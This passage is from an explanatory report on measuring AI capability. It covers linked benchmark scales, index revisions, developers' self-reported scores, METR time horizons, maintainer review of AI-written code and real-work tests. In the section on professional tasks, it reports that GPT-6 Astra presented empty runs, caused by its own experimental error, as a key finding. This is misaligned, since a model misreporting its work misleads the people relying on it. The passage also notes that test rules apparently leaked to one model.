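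The real calculation has the same structure but far more data. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was blank. A computer started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if the scale were stretched and the slopes flattened to match. Ho and colleagues therefore used one benchmark, WinoGrande, to set the scale's zero and unit.

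The calculation does not use release dates or the amount of computing used to train each model, so any rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores.

### Progress on the linked scale

Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which Ho and colleagues round to 0.6 in their shorter summary. That annual rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which came out five months apart. This doesn't show that the frontier advanced by a year's worth in five months, because GPT-4.5 was already behind OpenAI's o1 when it was released.

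Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the need for training compute. They assume that

C = k · ln(F) + b

where F is the amount of computing used in training, k is the benefit of adding more, and b covers everything else that makes training effective. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from computing alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. So each year, developers need about a sixth of the training compute to reach a given capability.

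That figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three families of Llama models, with four models each. The first two families imply annual reductions of about fivefold and fourfold, and the third implies about twentyfold. The full range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. Still, a single benchmark would usually saturate before anyone could attempt the calculation, which is a fair argument for linking scales.

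#### Looking for an acceleration

If AI systems start to speed up AI research, a linked scale might give early warning. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two to three months when the data had a moderate amount of noise. But the method also indicated an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average when the pace had not changed.

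Suppose the method checks 100 periods, ten of which contain a real doubling, and it catches all ten. It will also raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than one in four alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide when to investigate further.

On real data, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in about April 2024 by this method's estimate, slightly short of the threshold, which was a doubling. Using later data, Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its current scale since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. Gregory Lewis's objection about missing units applies to both results.

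### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

Epoch AI maintains a public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that blind guessing scores 0. When it knows the error rate of the answer key, it also sets the highest achievable score to 1, which matters for the original version of FrontierMath.

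Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the curve, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and only the distances between the numbers are meaningful.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but WeirdML has a shallower slope. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the frontier would cross that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in under a year on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with both easy and hard questions tends to have a shallow slope, so it stays useful for longer but distinguishes less clearly between similar models.

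The next table compares the index with scores on GPQA Diamond. The index values come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. The GPQA scores come from Vals AI, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's, which comes from OpenAI.

| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
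| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 94.6% | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond but is more than six points ahead on the index, and their intervals don't overlap. The index separates them because it includes harder tests. It also includes tests that no longer distinguish the best models, such as GPQA Diamond, MMLU and GSM8K, which connect today's models to those of 2023.

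The index still can't rank the leading models, because Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 161 and 162.5, with intervals about six points wide.

A linked scale is useful for measuring how far one developer trails another. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in March, so the lag was about four months. The lag was about seven months if Kimi's true score is at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, and about three months if it is at the top. These figures leave out the uncertainty in OpenAI's scores.

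Adding new results can also change old estimates. An Epoch AI analysis scored Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, and a later one scored it at 153.06. The change is well within the margin of error, but anyone citing a score should include its date.

### The limits of a single capability number

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't describe everything a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 40, it explained 81%. Some of the remaining variation comes from specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. The section on prediction describes a second factor in the scores that follows the same pattern.

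A highly specialised model can score low on the index even if it excels in its speciality. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help users who know which field matters to them.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Because the method uses each benchmark's average score, splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence without adding any information. For very hard new benchmarks, one lucky answer on a small test can noticeably change the estimated difficulty, because the difference between scoring 2% and 3% is 0.4 units on the logistic curve with a slope of 1. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks were.

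Leaks can distort the distances between models on a linked scale while hardly affecting their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a similar scale, built from 4,605 benchmark scores, to measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. Zhu estimated a fall of 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halve each year. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. This is also a serious problem for the claim about training compute, which depends on distances too.

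The links between benchmarks can also be weak. Anthropic built an internal version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models have scores on both Anthropic's private benchmarks and the public ones, so the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable, even though both use the same method.

To check the scale, Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. Epoch AI now includes METR's results among its 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the current index and METR's results is no longer independent evidence.

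### Replacing the tests

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index instead averages a small set of current tests and replaces those that are no longer useful. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the programming test LiveCodeBench, VentureBeat reported. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates version 4.2 to 4 September and version 4.3 to 7 September. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 retired tests.

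Version 5 followed on 27 October. It has nine tests, and those with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes or plans to publish) was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

Artificial Analysis had changed the measure, so the 12-point gap doesn't mean that open-weight models suddenly fell behind. Two of the new tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. Kimi trails Claude by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, and by 25 on Terminal-Bench Science, which has a weight of 15%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi has the highest score of any model.

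Dropping easy questions can widen a gap as well. Version 5 uses 40 of the 70 physics questions in a test called CritPt, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved every time. Claude scores 61% on those 40 and Kimi 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both models could solve all the easier questions, the gap on the full 70 would be 9 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared them would see a change even though the models were the same.

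The wider gap may still be more accurate. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which should make the gap larger on fresh or private tests. But HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench Science, where Kimi is furthest behind, are both public. Kimi's best result is also on a public test, and hidden rules for 34 of that test's 66 tasks seem to have leaked to the model. The leak could have narrowed the old gap, or Kimi could be better at that kind of task.

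Replacing tests keeps the index useful for choosing a model now, but makes it much less useful for comparing models over time. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 had scores for only the newest models. It switched to Epoch AI's index.

Artificial Analysis launched its own linked scale, the Progress Index, with version 5. *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The company says the index is meant to compare models released years apart on a consistent scale. It uses the Intelligence Index to rank current models and the Progress Index to chart trends, including the falling cost of reaching a given level of capability. NAEP has a similar split between its main and long-term tests, but the Progress Index links changing tests instead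 of keeping one test the same.

Outsiders can also link scores, as the blogger datamager did by relinking Artificial Analysis' data on a single scale. The model was the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose scores stay largely comparable even though the questions change every year. The SAT's makers did have to publish conversion tables when they redesigned the exam in 2016.

Linking works only if some models are run on both the old and new tests. Kolen recommends overlapping versions whenever NAEP changes its main test, and the same advice applies to AI evaluators. Running a dozen older models on each new test would add some cost, but it would keep scores comparable over time.

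### Developers' own scores

A shared scale's accuracy depends on the scores that go into it, and many of those come from the companies selling the models. The first section gave three results from Epoch AI's comparison of developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own. The table shows all seven models for which the developer had published a score. For the eighth, Mistral Large, Epoch AI used another evaluator's score.

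| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

No single difference is statistically significant, but six of the seven favour the developer. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time. The average difference is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1, so the results are consistent with no exaggeration and also with a typical exaggeration of two or three points. Even an exaggeration of that size would be small compared with the rise in GPQA Diamond scores since 2023, though it could easily change the order of two models with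 similar scores.

The scores also agreed closely in a more recent comparison. OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, and Artificial Analysis measured 63%, a difference of about one task out of 70.

### Effort settings

A model's score can depend far more on how the model is run than on who runs it. The two GPT-5.1 results in the first section differed by 21 points on the same questions. Most leading models now let users choose an effort level, which in practice controls how much text the model generates while reasoning. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

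That difference of 23 points is almost twice the gap between Claude and the best open-weight model. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, at maximum effort. The effect of the effort setting has also grown with the switch to harder tests. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference between scores at low and maximum effort was 10 points in version 4.3 and is 20 in version 5.

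Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per task at maximum effort and scores 55, which is 3 points behind Claude at maximum. A buyer who can spend only about a dollar per task would have to run Claude at low effort, where it scores 20 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol does at maximum.

When a model has been tested at several settings, both linked scales use its best result. Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark across all the settings tested, and Artificial Analysis plots the setting with the highest score. This makes sense for finding the limit of what a model can do, but choosing the highest of several noisy results biases scores upward. If scores vary by about 2 points from run to run, the best of four equally good settings will be about 2 points too high on average. The bias is probably largest for the most famous models,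 because they are likely to be tested at the most settings.

Part of the rise in capability comes from spending more on each answer. Zhu found that reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price of a token fell. The cost of a completed task therefore stopped falling, even though the quality-adjusted price per token kept dropping. Ideally, a chart of the best scores over time should include a second line showing the best score achievable at a fixed cost.

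### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead by choosing which scores to publish, even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a model's scores typically fall within 6 points above or below what its general capability would predict, about the size of BenchPress's prediction errors. A developer that runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best five will make the model look about 4 points better than it is. A linked scale can't correct for this from the published scores alone, because it treats a missing score as missing data rather than as a sign of a bad result.

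Epoch AI guards against selective reporting mainly by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable scores as well as favorable ones. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks in its index rely on developers' own reports, and nearly all of those are older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Selective reporting should therefore affect the scores of 2023 models more than those of current ones. If it made the early models look too good, the index slightly understates how much models have improved since.

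## Comparison with other measures: do score gains carry over to work

A scale built from benchmark scores is only as relevant to real work as the benchmarks in it. Researchers test that relevance by comparing the scores with outside measures, such as whether a software project would accept a model's code or how fast people work with the model's help.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use tests to study traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, using GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning through school arithmetic problems, scored by exact match with the right answer. A score of 95% shows that a model usually answers such problems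 correctly, but concluding that it's good at mathematical reasoning requires further evidence.

That evidence could be a correct prediction, such as that high scorers will do better at some later task. It could also come from other tests, since scores should agree more with tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones. AI benchmarks look weak on this second kind of evidence, because tests on different subjects rank models almost as similarly as tests on the same subject do.

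Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

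A human exam reused as an AI benchmark can give misleading results for reasons its writers never had to consider. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that success on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review measures whether benchmark makers followed good practice, not whether their scores are valid. A test with a vague definition might still predict useful work very well. The experts' judgments were also only moderately consistent. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

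### METR's time horizons

METR designed its time horizon to express AI ability in human terms. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β (beta) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 12-hour horizon is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to three hours.

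In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

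The same progress is making horizons harder to measure. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report, so fewer and fewer of them were hard enough for the best models to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

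Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to estimate how long they take humans instead of measuring it. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Longer tasks also tend to be harder to grade automatically. METR's November update added some that depend on judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Epoch AI found its evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. It warns that the speed-up may not extend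 to other work.

#### How solid the horizons are

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the measurements of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

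Task difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports Gregory Lewis's suspicion that the mix of tasks can make steady progress look like acceleration.

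### Why scores and horizons rise together

Models with higher benchmark scores tend to have longer horizons. Epoch's linked scale predicts horizons better than GPQA Diamond does, as the previous section noted. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, Ho and colleagues found that scores explained a median of 62% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted horizons less accurately than using the average horizon for every model. That is odd for a software test, though this result may also be based on few models.

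Their formula for converting a capability C on the linked scale into a horizon in minutes is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-4o about 7 minutes, o1 about 46 minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. Much of the increase from GPT-4o to o1 falls in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones.

A high correlation between two things that both grow over time isn't very surprising. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age, so pupils with bigger feet tend to know more words across a whole school. Suppose a model's release date explains 90% of the variation in its benchmark scores and 90% of the variation in its log horizon, and nothing else connects the two. The scores will still explain 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the variation in log horizons. But among models released in the same month, the scores would not help identify the one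 with the longest horizon.

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. This guards against a formula that fits only the models used to build it, but both groups cover the same years, so they share the same trend. The linked scale's advantage over GPQA Diamond could also reflect this trend, since combining many benchmarks would make the scale track the release date more closely. A better check would remove the time trend from both scores and horizons, then test whether models with unusually high scores for their release date also have unusually long horizons.

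### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified grades repairs with automated tests, but real projects also require approval from a maintainer, who decides what goes into the software. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written repairs, 265 of which had passed the tests. The repairs came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each repair.

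To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's repairs for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the test score. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, while the acceptance rate was about 32% with the adjustment and about 21% without it. METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 human repairs. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points.

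Some rejected repairs were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The test score and the acceptance rate also improved at different times. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That increase overstated its progress, because the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, mostly due to poor code quality. The score understated the next improvement, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 and mainly improved in code quality.

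Acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this finding is weak. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the faults. METR also assumed that the tests almost never reject a good repair, because it found one such case in the 27 tasks it checked. OpenAI's audit found many more tasks with unfair tests, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

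Benchmark makers have since started to test directly whether code is acceptable. Artificial Analysis now includes FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks from the company Cognition that grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 46%.

### How much AI speeds people up

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR says the maintainers' reviews make the slowdown slightly less surprising. Code that passes the tests can still need a lot of checking and repair.

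Models have improved a lot since then, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer kind of trial. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

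That is direct evidence that the progress between two models carried over to people's work. However, it comes from a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure. The trial also doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI, so it can't be compared with the 2025 result. Its design shares an advantage with fixed benchmarks, because METR can give the same task to people using future models.

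#### Evidence from inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of task their models can handle in the companies' own research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with task lengths calculated from the same models' positions on Epoch's scale. At 80% success, the calculated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's estimate and 41 times Google's.

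A few impossible tasks could account for part of this gap. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, perhaps because somebody described them badly, a model would need to solve 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a β of 1 in METR's curve, this would shorten its measured 80% horizon fourfold, from a quarter of h to a sixteenth. A 33-fold gap would require a share of impossible tasks close to 20%, and above 20% the model would have no 80% horizon at all. Real research work is probably also harder for models than benchmark tasks that take people the same time.

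However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. If so, models are already doing a great deal of useful work.

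Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence for faster progress also includes gains on a capability index built from benchmarks, so it partly depends on the scores whose relevance is in question.

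### Professional tasks

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

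An employer couldn't hand over 65% of the work on that basis, because a person would have had to reject or revise every output, according to Hong and colleagues. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about those models' abilities. The models that Hong and colleagues evaluated did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

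This may help explain why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. A rise from 40% to 65% saves little labour if someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, but a much smaller rise can save all of that labour if it brings the work up to an acceptable standard. Fable 5.1 reached that standard for making basic charts, and Epoch now partly automates the job.

Epoch also removed the chart task from the test, so the 65% figure excludes a success. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay flat even as models take over more of the work. A measure of progress should therefore include the removed tasks.

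In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability scale. None met the employee standard. A model can therefore rank at the top of the scale and still not be good enough for a particular job.

The model with the highest overall score may not be the best choice for a particular job. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index when it came out, but three other models each led one of the index's three tests of office work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was best at long office projects, Gemini 4 Argon at automating business tasks, and Muse Wonder Full at answering questions about long documents.

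### New results in mathematics

Score gains have carried over to work most clearly in mathematics. Models' results in school mathematics contests had improved enormously by 2025, and research results followed in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

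Leaked answers can't explain new results like the one on Navier–Stokes, because nobody had the answers beforehand. Lenient grading can't explain them either, because a proof checker accepts only valid steps. Rising scores on mathematics tests evidently reflected a growing ability to do mathematics, including the kind professionals care about.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on a huge number of problems, and researchers can safely discard the attempts that fail. One success in a thousand tries is enough to settle a conjecture, but a model that processes invoices or reads medical scans has to be right nearly every time.

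### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to test whether models can be relied on for easy tasks. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four similar prompts. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

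On single attempts, the top five of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98% right. Under the strictest scoring rule, a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. The top five averaged 85.8% under this rule, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, so on average they made at least one error in about 19 of the 136 families. The least reliable model scored only 18.6%, although it could solve nearly all the families when given several tries.

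The strict rule requires 16 correct answers per family. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. If all its errors fell in a few families that it always failed, it would pass 97%. The actual rate of 85.8% lies between these, so the models have some persistent weaknesses but also make occasional mistakes on prompts they can usually solve.

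Single-attempt accuracy can't distinguish consistent errors from random ones. Suppose one model always fails the same three tasks in a hundred, and another has a 3% chance of failing any task. Both average 97%. Users of the first model can learn which tasks not to give it, and users of the second can ask each question several times and take the most common answer, but neither remedy works well for the other model.

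Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped the models much less than it did with text. A company that wants to automate work with images should therefore be more cautious than the overall score alone would warrant.

The 85.8% doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to a human. As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions that models had failed lowers the scores. One of the five models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, so some prompts may never have been hard for the best models.

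Humanity's First Exam is also a fixed benchmark, and developers can prepare for it like any other. Google has published about 20% of the prompts and kept the rest private. The top models already score too close to the maximum on single attempts to separate easily, and the best one passes 92.4% of the families even under the strict rule. Evaluators could apply that rule to older tests too. Models that tie on GPQA Diamond might differ in how many of the 198 questions they get right every time.
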